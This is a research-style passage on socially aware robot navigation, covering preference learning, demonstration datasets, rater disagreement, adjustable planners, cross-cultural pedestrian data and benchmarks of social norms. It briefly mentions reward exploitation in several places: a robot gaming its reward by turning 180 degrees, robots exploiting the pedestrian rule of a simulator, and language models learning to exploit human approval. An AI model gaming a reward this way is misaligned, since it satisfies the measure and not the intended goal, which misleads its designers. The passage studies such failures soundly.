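A designer can also let people judge what is rude. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, argue that rewarding a robot for keeping its distance misses much of what makes people comfortable. They also warn of "reward exploitation," where the robot earns its reward through unnatural behavior, such as frequently turning 180 degrees to avoid getting too close.

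In their method, the robot first explores the simulator with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The researchers add 500 demonstrations that they steered with a keyboard. Then ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, compare pairs of clips of about 15 seconds and say which they prefer, for a total of 1,500 comparisons. A neural network learns a reward from these, using the rule

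P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the learned rewards added up over each clip. If one clip's total is a point higher, the rule predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time. The robot then trains on the learned reward. The raters also judge the demonstrations, so a clumsy one does not count as good behavior just because a person was steering.

In simulation with 15 pedestrians, this robot spent 4.8% of its time within 30 centimeters of somebody, compared with 25.1% for a version of the Lausanne method, and it also arrived sooner. A simpler version of the robot, without the demonstrations and the exploration, spent 6.1% of its time that close, so most of the improvement seems to come from the comparisons. But the test somewhat favored the new method, because the hand-written reward penalizes the other robots only for coming within 20 centimeters,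 so they weren't trained to keep the 30 centimeters used for scoring.

Wang and colleagues also made their robot invisible to the simulated people so that it couldn't force them to yield. The raters therefore never saw anyone respond to the robot. They could object when it cut somebody off, but they couldn't show whether they would want it to go ahead when somebody made room for it. A learned reward avoids the gaps in a hand-written one but can have others. Similarly, language models trained on human approval can learn to exploit that approval, as a later section discusses.

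The researchers then put the learned policy on a real robot. Ten participants, eight of them men and averaging about 22 years old, walked around it in two groups. Each group met three versions of the robot in three scenarios, without knowing which version was running. Participants who had come close to the robot rated the version trained on preferences as clearly more comfortable and more natural. Those who had kept their distance saw little difference in comfort. One participant liked that the robot turned right early to leave enough space.

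To protect the hardware, the researchers forced the robot to stop whenever its policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees. Participants complained that the version trained with the Lausanne method kept stopping suddenly, and some of those stops may have come from this rule. The policy would still be partly responsible for them, because it commanded such sharp turns. But the study compared policies combined with a safety rule, and a different rule might have changed the ratings.

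### Leaving the simulator

Most of the success rates above come from robots tested in the simulator where they trained. The tests use new random starting positions, often 500 of them, so the robots have not memorized the encounters. But the simulated people follow the same rule in testing as in training. A robot that had learned to exploit that rule would do at least as well in the test as a considerate one, and probably better.

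Even small changes within a simulator can greatly lower a robot's success rate. Zhou and colleagues trained an existing network with the usual reward among five simulated people. It succeeded 92.9% of the time with five people but only 68.0% with twenty. The same network reached 87.0% with twenty people when it had trained with that many, so much of the drop came from training with fewer people rather than from the harder task. The Stanford robot succeeded in 96% of runs in a complex layout of simple walls that it had not trained on, but only 77% in a scanned supermarket and 66% in a scanned apartment, although the rule that steered the people had not changed.

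There is much less evidence from tests with real people than from simulation. Chen's group in Lausanne and Liu's group each showed on video that their robot could move among people, but reported no success rates. Liu's group adds that errors in locating people made their robot behave differently than in simulation. The robot that Yao's group built succeeded in 94% to nearly 100% of simulated runs. In real halls and a narrow corridor, it got through safely in most tests, but in a few it did not avoid the pedestrian in front of it. The group gives no count and suggests adding a safety rule. One would expect a robot trained among people who move to drive at the person ahead, but a missed detection by the camera could have had the same result, and the group does not say which it was.

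A success rate in a real building would not settle the matter either. If people jump out of the way, the robot still arrives quickly and without collisions, so it scores well on the usual measures. Researchers would also have to measure how people react. Agrawal and colleagues could run each encounter twice because their pedestrians were simulated, but nobody can repeat a real encounter under identical conditions. Researchers could instead send the robot and a person along the same route at alternating times, and record how far oncoming people move aside for each.

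## Teachers and judges who disagree about how a robot should behave

Researchers can steer a robot through real crowds and train it to copy their steering, instead of letting it practice among simulated people. The robot then has no flawed simulation to exploit. But each person who teaches the robot or later judges it has their own idea of good manners.

### Four people with a joystick

*Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) presents 8.7 hours of demonstrations for robots to learn from. Four people, including two of the paper's co-authors, steered a four-legged robot called Spot and a small wheeled one called Jackal around the University of Texas at Austin campus. They covered 25 miles in 138 trips at busy times of day, including two football game days near the stadium. The researchers labeled each trip with the kinds of encounters that occurred.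 They recorded passing a group in conversation 38 times and crossing a waiting line six times.

Karnan and colleagues tested whether there is more than one considerate way to drive, using sixteen trips that two of the drivers had made along the same campus road. They trained a neural network on twelve of the trips to identify the driver from ten seconds of recordings, then tested it on the other four. It identified the right driver 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that more than one strategy can be socially compliant in the same scene.

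The two drivers clearly differed, but perhaps not in manners. The network also received the joystick commands and the robot's accelerations, so it could have recognized one driver's jerky handling of the joystick. With only four test trips, it could also have picked up on how busy the road was on a particular day. Both drivers are only assumed to have been considerate, because the people they passed gave no ratings. Those people may also have been reacting to the driver, who walked about two meters behind the robot. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends that the operator ideally not affect the interaction between robot and people.

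Karnan and colleagues then trained a planner to imitate the drivers and tested it on fourteen people, who either stood in the robot's way or walked toward it. On a five-point scale, participants rated it 4.39 for being considerate and 4.71 for how safe they felt. A standard planner called move_base, which has no special rules for people, scored 2.86 and 2.89. In these two simple encounters, the robot learned something useful despite the differences between the drivers.

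### How often an ordinary planner does the same

Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, used the same recordings to check how often an ordinary planner would have gone where the driver went. They gave four planners the scenes from SCAND, each with a destination ten meters ahead on the driver's path. They counted a plan as socially compliant if the Hausdorff distance between its path and the driver's was below a small threshold. This distance is the farthest that any point on one path lies from the other.

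In over 80% of the scenes, move_base stayed within one meter of the driver's path. It did better than the other three planners, although it was the only one that didn't account for social factors. In roughly 5% of the scenes, the planners were more than three meters from the driver's path. Raj and colleagues inspected 50 of these scenes and found that they often called for more sophisticated reasoning. At a waiting line, for example, the robot should approach carefully and expect people to make room.

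Most of the time, a considerate driver and a planner without manners take much the same path. If the scenes are spread evenly over the recordings, the 5% is about 26 minutes out of 8.7 hours. A robot could ignore every norm and still have a good average score over whole trips, so a test of manners has to focus on the few encounters where manners change the path.

But the 80% is hard to interpret. The planners' destination came from the driver's path, so it already indicated roughly which way she had gone. One meter is also a generous margin. Suppose the driver passes a standing person on the left, with 0.8 meters between the robot's center and the person's. A plan that goes straight through the person counts as compliant because it is at most 0.8 meters from the driver's path, while one that passes just as politely on the right doesn't, because it is well over a meter away. Raj and colleagues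 acknowledge in a footnote that the demonstration may not be the only compliant behavior. Karnan also treats the demonstrations as the "ground truth" in his dissertation.

Raj and colleagues used their result to build a planner that follows move_base by default and switches to imitating the drivers when a classifier expects move_base to fail. Imitation alone had done better than move_base on SCAND but much worse in encounters they staged in a lab. They tested all three planners on two robots, in three kinds of encounter with real people. The combined planner got the highest average rating in four of the six combinations of robot and encounter.

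### Four kinds of disagreement

Two drivers may steer a robot along different paths around the same person for several reasons. The usual remedy is to average the paths, which works in some cases. But if one driver passes on the left and the other on the right, the average path can lead the robot into the person.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What the average does |
|---|---|---|
| Variation from run to run | One driver leaves 0.7 m on Monday and 0.9 m on Tuesday | Gives 0.8 m, probably about what she intends |
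| Equally good alternatives | Half the drivers pass 0.8 m to the left, half 0.8 m to the right | Runs into the person |
| Differing tastes | One person likes a gap of 0.6 m, another 1.2 m | Gives 0.9 m, which both can probably live with |
| Conflicting interests | The owner wants the robot to hurry, the person in its way wants it to wait | Gives a compromise that depends on whom the researchers recorded |

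Robots average their teachers more often than one might think, because a common way of training them does it automatically. Karnan and colleagues trained their planner to make the mean squared difference from the drivers' paths and commands as small as possible. Let *a* be how far to the left of the person the robot passes, in meters. If half the drivers passed at 0.8 and half at −0.8, the mean squared difference is

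½(a − 0.8)² + ½(a + 0.8)² = a² + 0.64

This is smallest at a = 0, a path straight through the person. Passing on either side, as every driver did, gives 1.28, which is twice as high. The average path can still hit the person when most drivers choose the same side. If 80% of them go left, the average path is 0.48 meters to the left, and a robot and a person who are each 0.6 meters wide still collide. The average path clears the person only if more than seven in eight drivers choose the same side.

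The SCAND planner did not run people over, probably because the scene usually indicated which side to pass on. People rarely stand exactly in the middle, and the planner also received move_base's path as an input, which already passes on one side or the other. The danger is greatest in head-on encounters where nothing favors either side, which are the encounters that conventions exist to settle.

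Drivers who pass people on the left and drivers who pass on the right want the same thing, but averaging their paths fails because the paths in between lead toward the person being passed. Preferences about distance can be averaged, because every gap between 0.6 and 1.2 meters is safe. At 0.9 meters, someone who prefers more room is slightly uneasy and someone who prefers less finds the robot a little overcautious, but neither is badly off.

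Averaging people's preferences works only as long as small departures from what they want do little harm. Suppose nineteen people are happy with 0.8 meters, and the twentieth, who is afraid of dogs and sees Spot coming, needs 2 meters. The average is 0.86 meters, so her needs have almost no effect on the robot. Passing too close is usually worse than passing too wide, so a designer who must choose one distance for everybody should probably choose more than the average.

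When the people steering a robot and the pedestrians around it have conflicting interests, the problem starts with whose choices are recorded, before any averaging. SCAND contains only the choices of the four people who steered. They presumably tried to be considerate, but nobody asked the pedestrians to steer or to say what they thought. Recording a hundred more drivers would give a more precise average of how drivers behave, but it would still leave out the pedestrians' views.

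Recordings aren't labeled with the kind of disagreement they contain. A researcher can measure how much one driver varies by having her repeat a route. But if two drivers consistently leave different gaps, the researcher would have to ask them whether they have different tastes or one of them was just in a hurry to finish.

### How far judges agree

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) had four people score scenes with a robot on two questions. Each scored 200 scenes twice, and every pair of raters had at least 609 scenes in common. On the first question, the raters agreed almost perfectly with themselves, and most pairs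 agreed substantially with each other. Agreement was generally lower on the second question, which the researchers attribute to differing views on how a robot should move to reach its destination efficiently. Four raters are too few to say much about the public, but they differed more from each other than from themselves, which is consistent with differences in taste and not only random variation in each person's scores.

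Bigger studies sometimes remove disagreement between raters. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a network to score a robot's whole path the way people would. They showed 49 people videos of robots from above and had them score the videos on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good." They also told the raters what errand the robot was on, because passing people at high speed is more appropriate for a robot carrying urgent medical equipment than for one going back to recharge. Otherwise, two raters might disagree only because they imagined different errands.

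Each survey included 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. The researchers excluded the 15 people who did not answer all of them. Of the other 34, they dropped eight for contradicting themselves and six for departing too far from the average opinion. They report that 22 remained, so two people probably failed both tests, and about four were dropped only because they disagreed with the rest.

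Removing raters who contradict themselves reduces noise, but removing those who disagree with the average makes the remaining ratings look more reliable by discarding evidence that tastes differ. The cutoffs were lenient, so the people dropped must have differed a lot from the others, and some may have misunderstood the task. But someone who is afraid of dogs would look the same in these data, and the recorded age, gender and country of each rater wouldn't identify her. *StARS* (2026) instead models what is appropriate for each person separately, much as a recommender system models tastes in films.

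Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, measured agreement on a larger scale, using 60 crowded scenes from SCAND, each made up of ten images covering 2.5 seconds. They wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about the scenes, such as whether a person is in the robot's way, or whether the robot is avoiding, overtaking, following, yielding to or not considering that person. They put the questions to several vision-language models (AI systems that take both images and text) and to 153 people in the United States, at least five per scene.

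An answer's score is the share of participants who gave the same answer. If three out of five say the robot is avoiding someone and two say it is yielding to her, "avoiding" scores 0.6 and "yielding" 0.4. Because participants disagree, even someone who always picks the most popular answer scores less than 1.

| Source of the answers | All questions | Where people and the goal are | How robot and people interact |
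|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Average participant | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Munje and colleagues emphasize that the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did worse than simple rules based on people's positions. It also agreed with the participants slightly more often than they agreed with each other. (Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the scores say little about current ones.)

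The participants' agreement of 0.62 on social questions probably doesn't measure how much people disagree about manners. They agreed even less about where people were standing, which is a matter of fact, so part of the disagreement must come from unclear images or careless answers. The comparison is rough, because some questions offer more options than others.

It is more informative to count the answers that no participant gave, because this distinguishes a model that agrees with a minority from one that has misread the scene. Such answers made up 6% of o4-mini's and 24% of GPT-4o's. o4-mini rarely answered that the robot was yielding to somebody, but in 57% of the cases where it did, no participant had said so.

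In a smaller test, the models chose the robot's next position from several marked on the image. On its own, o4-mini matched the driver's choice 36% of the time, and 46% of the time when it was told how most participants had interpreted the scene. Because these figures compare the model with a single driver, a different but equally polite choice counts as wrong.

Most of these judges watched somebody else's encounter, but in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), people in virtual reality followed a robot through a warehouse themselves and rated how competent it was and how clear its intentions were. They also rated how surprising it was, but the researchers left those ratings out because surprise can be good or bad, so two people could give the same rating and mean opposite things.

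### Planners with adjustable manners

A robot can handle equally good alternatives by learning all of them and then committing to one. The Freiburg wheelchair did this with its separate distribution over ways of passing. Newer planners often use diffusion models, which start from a random path and remove the randomness in steps until a plausible path remains. Different random starts can lead to a path on the left or one on the right, but should rarely lead to one through the middle. The robot must then keep to the side it chose, because if it drew a new path several times a second and picked the side by chance each time, it would waver from side to side in front of the person.

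For differing tastes, a robot can take the preference as an input. de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations*, trained a single policy with the reward

R = r_baseline + λ₁·r_demonstration + λ₂·r_distance + λ₃·r_efficiency

The baseline covers reaching the destination without collisions, and its weight never changes. The other three terms penalize the robot for moving differently from a demonstration, for coming close to the person and for taking time. Each can subtract up to 10 points per step. The distance penalty, for example, is about 3.5 points before weighting at one meter from the person and about 7.8 at half a meter. During training, the weights λ vary and the policy receives them as an input, so adjusting them later changes how the robot drives without retraining.

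The demonstration, though, was a scripted maneuver rather than one given by a user. The robot drives until it is one meter from the person, turns left and circles around her. The researchers chose this maneuver because it conflicts with both keeping away and arriving quickly, which makes the effect of the weights easy to see. Each scene also had only one person, so there was no one else who could want something different.

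Few people could say what λ₂ should be, so the system in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) lets users state their wishes in ordinary language. One AI model describes what the robot's camera sees, a second turns the user's request into a written rule for that kind of situation, and a third turns the rules into weights. Users can read and change the rules. In a study, 24 participants rated how understandable the rules were, and those from the better of two language models averaged 6.35 out of 7. Participants rated only the rules and explanations, not a robot that followed them.

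The researchers tested the driving separately, in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs per setting. When they asked for more distance from people, the average distance grew from 1.01 to 1.25 meters in the office and from 1.42 to 2.01 meters in the kitchen. When they asked for efficiency in the kitchen, the robot took a shorter path, 2.96 meters instead of 3.26, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 meters per second. By these averages, the trip would have taken about 33 seconds instead of 14, which is not what a user in a hurry would have wanted.

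Sethuraman and colleagues' system deletes an old rule when a new request contradicts it. If two people share a kitchen and one wants the robot to hurry while the other wants it to go slowly, the robot obeys whoever spoke last. The researchers note that conflicting preferences might cause problems and suggest asking the user in such cases, but they leave this to future work.

*SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot's operator four settings, each from −1 to +1, for how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it yields and how much it respects groups. The planner is a diffusion model that, at each step, estimates how the path should change with and without the requested style, then exaggerates the difference. The training examples came from a hand-written cost function, so the people who designed that function decided what each setting means.

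The dials changed the robot's behavior as intended in 500 simulated encounters per setting. Turning the distance dial from −1 to +1 raised the average distance to the nearest person from 2.27 to 3.28 meters. The side dial switched the side on which the robot mostly passed people. The robot never collided with anybody in these runs, although the simulated people did not react to it. With some settings, it ran out of time in up to 9% of encounters. Schaible and colleagues also ran the planner on a real robot but report no ratings from people.

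The dials affect one another. At the neutral setting, the robot spent 18% of the time between two people walking together, and this fell to 7.5% with the group dial at +1. It spent no time there with the distance dial at +1 and the group dial at neutral, but 17% with the group dial at its maximum and the distance dial at its minimum. The planner also divides a fixed total amount of exaggeration among the dials in use, so each has less effect when all four are turned. Schaible and colleagues think this may explain why the robot kept to its side less consistently in that case.

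### Who sets the dial

A dial makes it clear that somebody is choosing how the robot treats people, but it doesn't settle who should choose. In a kitchen, the person who sets the dial usually has to live with the result too, but on a sidewalk the owner's choice affects strangers.

Suppose a delivery company can save 20 seconds per trip by setting its robot to yield less. The robot meets 30 people on the way, and each loses a second by hesitating or stepping aside. Together they lose 30 seconds, more than the company gains. But the company doesn't pay for that time and no pedestrian loses enough to complain, so the company would still choose the lower setting.

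Letting pedestrians decide how the robot should behave has problems too. Each would probably want the robot to yield to her every time, because yielding delays the customer waiting for dinner, not her. Schaible and colleagues warn that very cautious settings can make the robot freeze in dense crowds. Two people who approach together may also want different things, and the robot hardly has time to ask them. The system by Sethuraman and colleagues takes about ten seconds to describe a scene, and by then a pedestrian has walked past.

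Who should choose a robot's settings may depend on the kind of disagreement. The passing side is a convention and involves no conflict, so anyone who knows which side people use can set it. Tastes differ about distance, so someone could ask the people who use the building, including those with unusual needs, and then choose a generous value. Yielding involves a conflict of interest, so it seems reasonable for someone answerable to both sides, such as a building manager or a city council, to set the minimum a robot must yield and let owners choose anything more considerate. That minimum could be lower for a person in a robotic wheelchair than for a delivery company. These are arguments about fairness, and none of the experiments with adjustable planners tests them.

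The minimum should apply to the robot's behavior, not its dial settings. If a city required the group dial to be at +1, a robot whose owner had turned down the distance dial could still drive between people walking together about a sixth of the time. The city would do better to limit how often a robot splits groups or how far people have to move out of its way.

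## The same corridor in five countries

A city that limits how often robots may split up groups has to judge what bothers people on its own sidewalks, and something else may bother people in another country. Until recently, researchers had few recordings for comparing places. Marpally and colleagues list 18 earlier collections of pedestrian tracks, 17 of which were each recorded in a single country. Their collection, ACME, covers eight sites in five countries: three in the United States, two in Japan, and one each in Singapore, Spain and Germany. Seven are university campuses, and the eighth is Miraikan, a Japanese science museum.

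ACME contains 29.35 hours of recordings from robots among people and 43.5 hours of overhead video in which the researchers tracked pedestrians. The researchers count seven robots, ranging from four-legged machines to a wheeled suitcase that a person holds by the handle.

People controlled all of the robots. The operator chose a destination before each run, so every recording shows a robot heading somewhere. Operators stayed as far away as they safely could so that pedestrians would think the robot was driving itself, though they couldn't do this with the suitcase. They discarded runs that went wrong, for instance because a passer-by stopped to chat. Annotators then labeled the situations in each run, marking 1,854 cases of passing a group in conversation and 328 of crossing a waiting line, compared with 38 and six in the Texas recordings.

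Overhead cameras filmed seven of the sites. A program tracked the pedestrians, and people checked and corrected the tracks, for example where the program had confused two walkers. This produced about 72,000 tracks.

### How models trained elsewhere did

Marpally and colleagues tested two networks that steer robots using camera images, ViNT and NoMaD. They measured how far each network's predicted endpoint was from where the human operator had driven. ViNT was off by 0.85 meters on ACME and 0.46 meters on the Texas recordings, and NoMaD by 1.44 and 0.79 meters. But both networks had trained on the Texas recordings. On MuSoHu, another earlier collection that they had not trained on, their errors were 0.83 and 1.53 meters. Both networks were less accurate on unfamiliar recordings, but about as accurate on ACME's recordings from five countries as on MuSoHu.

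The researchers also repeated the Texas comparison between an ordinary planner and a considerate driver. The planner strayed about as far from the drivers' paths on ACME as on the older collections. It failed to find a path at least twice as often on ACME, mainly because somebody was standing on the spot it had to reach. ACME is therefore a harder collection, but the added difficulty has little to do with unwritten norms.

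The programs that predict where pedestrians will walk lost more accuracy. All five had been trained on ETH and UCY, two small, mostly outdoor datasets that researchers have long used for this purpose. Each program was given 3.2 seconds of a person's track and guessed the next 4.8 seconds 20 times, and only its best guess counted. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and real positions, in meters.

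| Program | ETH and UCY | ACME, everyone | ACME, moving people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGAN | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| SGNet | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| TUTR | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| MoFlow | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The last column matters most because many people in ACME stand still, so a program can predict their positions almost perfectly. For people who were walking, the average error was about two and a half times as large as on ETH and UCY.

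Marpally and colleagues' benchmark shows that models trained on narrow data generalize poorly to ACME. They write that it demonstrates poor generalization across cultures and places, but the published errors combine all the sites, so they don't show whether the models did worse in Singapore than in Michigan. ACME also differs from the older recordings in how crowded the sites are, how many are indoors, and whether robots are present, and any of these differences could account for the larger errors.

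For a better test, researchers could train a program on two of the three American campuses, then test it on the third and on Singapore. If the error rose much more in Singapore than on the third campus, culture would become a more plausible explanation, although crowding could also explain the difference.

The robot data also don't separate the effect of culture from other causes. The same type of suitcase robot traveled through an American university and two Japanese sites, but one of the Japanese sites was a museum, where visitors stop to look at exhibits. Marpally and colleagues plan to run several robots in the same location, which would at least separate the effect of the robot's body from that of its surroundings.

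### Which side, and how far apart

Marpally and colleagues treat it as well known that people prefer the right-hand side of a walkway in the United States, Spain and Germany, and the left in Singapore, Japan and India. Their overhead tracks can be used to check this in four of the six countries. For each pair of moving pedestrians who came within four meters of each other, they recorded the direction of the other person at the moment the two were closest. If the other person was mostly on the left, people were passing on the right.

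| Country | Side, as stated | What the tracks show |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Right | Right, on all three campuses |
| Germany | Right | Strongly right, in open areas |
| Singapore | Left | Left in open areas and wide corridors, less clearly in narrow ones |
| Japan | Left | The same pattern, at the museum |
| Spain | Right | No overhead camera |
| India | Left | No recording site |

The researchers conclude that people tend to walk on the same side as they drive. That holds for the four countries they measured, but the earlier study by Moussaïd and colleagues pointed to parts of Great Britain where people drive on the left and walk on the right. A robot maker who relied on traffic laws instead of measuring how people walk would choose the wrong side in those places.

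Even where people keep left, a robot should not treat that as a fixed rule. In crowded places, people follow each other in lanes, so the tracks show many more close encounters directly in front of and behind them. A robot joining a crowd like this should probably follow a lane going its way, whichever side the lane is on.

Distances are harder to compare. Marpally and colleagues cite a large study by Sorokowska and colleagues (2017), which found that the distances people prefer when they interact vary significantly with country, age and gender. Because age and gender matter, a single figure for a country would be wrong for many of its people. In ACME's own data on passing distance, the space people kept in front of them in open areas was similar everywhere, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. At the three sites with both open areas and corridors, people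 left less room at their sides in the corridors. The researchers warn against attributing differences in that sideways room to culture, because one site's wide corridor may be wider than another's.

Differences in walking speed are no easier to explain. Speed hardly changed between open areas and corridors at the same site, so the researchers conclude that culture and the general character of a location matter more than layout. But people walked fastest at the sites with the most outdoor recordings and slowly in the museum, and the museum setting is enough to explain the slow pace there without appealing to Japanese culture.

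### What a rule is for and the form it takes locally

People who keep right in a hallway and leave 80 centimeters between them avoid touching or alarming each other. Those are the purposes of the rule, and the side and the distance are its local form. ACME doesn't distinguish between purpose and local form, but its recordings show why the distinction is hard for a machine to learn.

A robot that has seen only this hallway could have learned either "keep right and leave 80 centimeters" or "take the side that people here expect, and leave enough room that nobody flinches." Both rules predict every pass in the recordings. In Singapore, a robot following the first rule would take the wrong side, while one following the second would find out which side people use.

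Recordings from a second place help, as the longer detour did in the office with two routes to the exit, because whatever changes between places is probably local form and whatever stays the same may be purpose. But the learner also has to work out what the form depends on. In ACME, the researchers found people keeping left at two sites, in Singapore and at the Japanese museum, and both are more crowded than the sites where people keep right. A program given crowd density but not the country could learn that people keep left in crowds, and it would then walk on the left in a packed German station.

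Suppose a robot is carrying linen along the right side of a hospital corridor 2.4 meters wide when staff run toward it with a patient's bed. The bed and the people beside it take up 1.6 meters, so a robot 60 centimeters wide would have only 10 centimeters on each side if it were centered in the remaining space. A robot that had learned always to keep 80 centimeters from people would find no acceptable path and might stop in the way. If it had learned the purpose of that gap, it could back into an open doorway, even on the left, where it normally shouldn't be.

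A robot needs to know the local form of the norm as well as its purpose, because people use that form to predict what others will do. If the staff expect the robot to stay on the right and steer the bed left to get around it, a last-second dash to a doorway on the left puts the robot in front of the bed. A robot that departs from the local form has to do so early enough for people to notice.

At a station at rush hour, the side a robot passes on matters less and the distance it keeps from people matters more. A robot half a meter wide that wants 80 centimeters on each side needs a gap of 2.1 meters. If the gaps between people are 1.5 meters, it will wait until the rush is over. With half the clearance, it needs only 1.3 meters and can get through. The smaller clearance is just as considerate there, because someone who would be uneasy if a stranger came within 40 centimeters of her in an empty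 hallway expects it on a crowded platform.

Schaible and colleagues point out that the caution suited to a quiet care facility becomes obstructive in a busy concourse. Their planner lets an operator adjust the distance the robot keeps, so it can follow the local norm without being retrained. They based the scale of this setting on the zones from Edward Hall's work on personal space: about 0.5 meters for intimate distance, 1.2 for personal and 3.7 for social. But a hospital hallway can be quiet one minute and have a bed rushing through it the next, so a setting chosen once for the whole building would sometimes be wrong.

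### A robot dog and a vacuum cleaner

The guidelines by Francis and colleagues for evaluating robots among people include "contextual appropriateness" as one of eight principles. As Marpally and colleagues describe it, a robot's behavior must take account of culture, environment, task and the relations between the people involved. In their example, behavior that seems safe and appropriate from a vacuum-cleaning robot in a spacious, nearly empty corridor may seem inefficient or obstructive from a robot dog in a narrow, busy walkway. The two cases differ in the robot, the width of the corridor and the number of people, so the example doesn't show what difference the robot's body makes.

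In the same corridor, keeping right makes sense for the robot dog, which is on its way somewhere. The robot vacuum cleaner has to cover the whole floor, and keeping right in both directions would leave the middle dirty. It should still stay out of people's way, perhaps by waiting at the wall until they have passed. The dog may need to leave more room because some people are afraid of dogs, while the risk with the vacuum cleaner is that people may trip over it.

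In ACME, operators could play "Excuse Me," "Please Give Way" or "Attention, Robot Here" over their robots' loudspeakers. Operators in Singapore, whose robot dog is at most 40 centimeters tall, used "Attention, Robot Here" across a wider range of crowding than operators in Spain, whose service robot is 1.33 meters tall. The researchers find this consistent with people overlooking a small robot.

At the two Japanese sites, operators spoke much less often. The researchers suggest this was because a person was holding the suitcase, pedestrians responded mainly to that person, and the operators could steer through a crowd so skillfully that they rarely had to speak. A program that learned from these recordings with only a country label might instead learn to keep robots quiet in Japan.

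Contextual appropriateness is useful as a checklist because an evaluator who uses it will know not to trust a score from a single campus. But it doesn't specify how behavior should change with the context, which has to be worked out for each one. Five countries, three kinds of layout and seven robots make 105 combinations. With one robot at each of eight sites, ACME can cover at most 24 of them, and it includes no hospital or station. A robot maker can't record every combination, so the robot has to get some of its knowledge from other sources.

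### Asking a model that has read about norms

One possible source is a vision-language model. Such models train on text that describes hospitals, rush hours and people who are afraid of dogs, and that often gives the reasons for a rule, which pedestrian tracks don't contain. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), four models from 2025, working from text alone, predicted norms with smaller average errors than at least 96% of the 555 people in the comparison.

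Judging norms from video is harder. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) turns 1,077 clips filmed by people wearing cameras into 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what the wearer should do next. In one clip, a companion's boot is stuck in mud. The wearer could step into the mud to help, keep a polite distance and offer encouragement, take another route, or go to dry ground and let the companion hold on to her. The last answer is correct because it helps without getting a second person stuck. Models taking the test must also choose the reason for the action, and the main score counts only questions where both answers are right.

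An AI model wrote most of the options, and the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video. Two people then checked each remaining question. For a smaller set of 200 questions, the researchers required five people to agree.

| | All 1,853 questions | 200 verified questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 53.9% | 64.7% |
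| Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | 27.8% | 20.0% |
| Always giving the same answer | 25.3% | 25.3% |

People score 100% on the verified set because the researchers selected its questions for agreement. The model scores date from mid-2025. Companies have released much stronger models since, so the scores no longer show what the best systems can do.

The models may keep making the same kinds of error even as their scores change. In 100 questions the researchers examined closely, over 70% of the models' errors came from faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% from misreading the scene. In the crowded scenes that Munje and colleagues used, models also misjudged what was happening. Mistakes in deciding which of two conflicting norms came first made up a larger share of errors for better models, and a still larger share for people. The robot in the hospital corridor faces this kind of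 decision.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o the five most similar questions with their answers, its score on questions it hadn't seen rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, but random examples raised it only to 41.3%. On 11 questions about videos of robot assistants, similar examples raised the number it got right from one to five; people got eight right. That is too few questions to conclude much about robots.

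### What these tests leave out

Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that all of EgoNormia's annotators were from the United States, and stress that the test describes norms and doesn't prescribe them. The clips come from several cultures, but the correct answer is the one those annotators agreed on, so the test can't show whether a model would change its answer between Ann Arbor and Singapore. Requiring agreement also removes questions on which reasonable people differ. And since the models received one frame per second without sound, the test reveals little about the half second in which a robot has to start moving aside.

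The test is also easier than real life because every option is something the camera wearer could do. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced one option with something another person in the scene was already doing. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than those in the original test, fell by nearly half. They then wrote 1,000 questions about photographs in which copying someone else is always wrong. In a photograph taken from behind home plate, for example, the right action is the umpire's, not the batter's. GPT-5.4 got 66.1% right overall, scoring 94.3% when the right answer was to watch or wait and 50.9% when it was to do something. One person who answered 200 of the questions got 94.5%. A robot that confuses its own role with other people's might see nurses running beside a bed and run along with them.

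In everyday life, nobody tells a robot when a norm applies. *NormAct* (2026) therefore gives an agent a task in which a norm applies but the instructions don't mention it. The researchers also trained a small model to look at a scene and state the relevant norm in two sentences. It learned from descriptions that GPT-5.4 wrote after being given the norm, so someone still had to identify the norm beforehand.

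A model may also enter a place whose rules nobody has written about. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put a model into a simulated community, such as a café or a post office, with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. The rule might forbid using a certain door or require people to queue in a zigzag. The model had 200 steps to do its own errands and watch five to nine others, and a red X appeared over anyone who broke the rule. It then had to complete two goals without breaking the rule, relying on what it had inferred. The best of the models tested, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, managed this 55.3% of the time.

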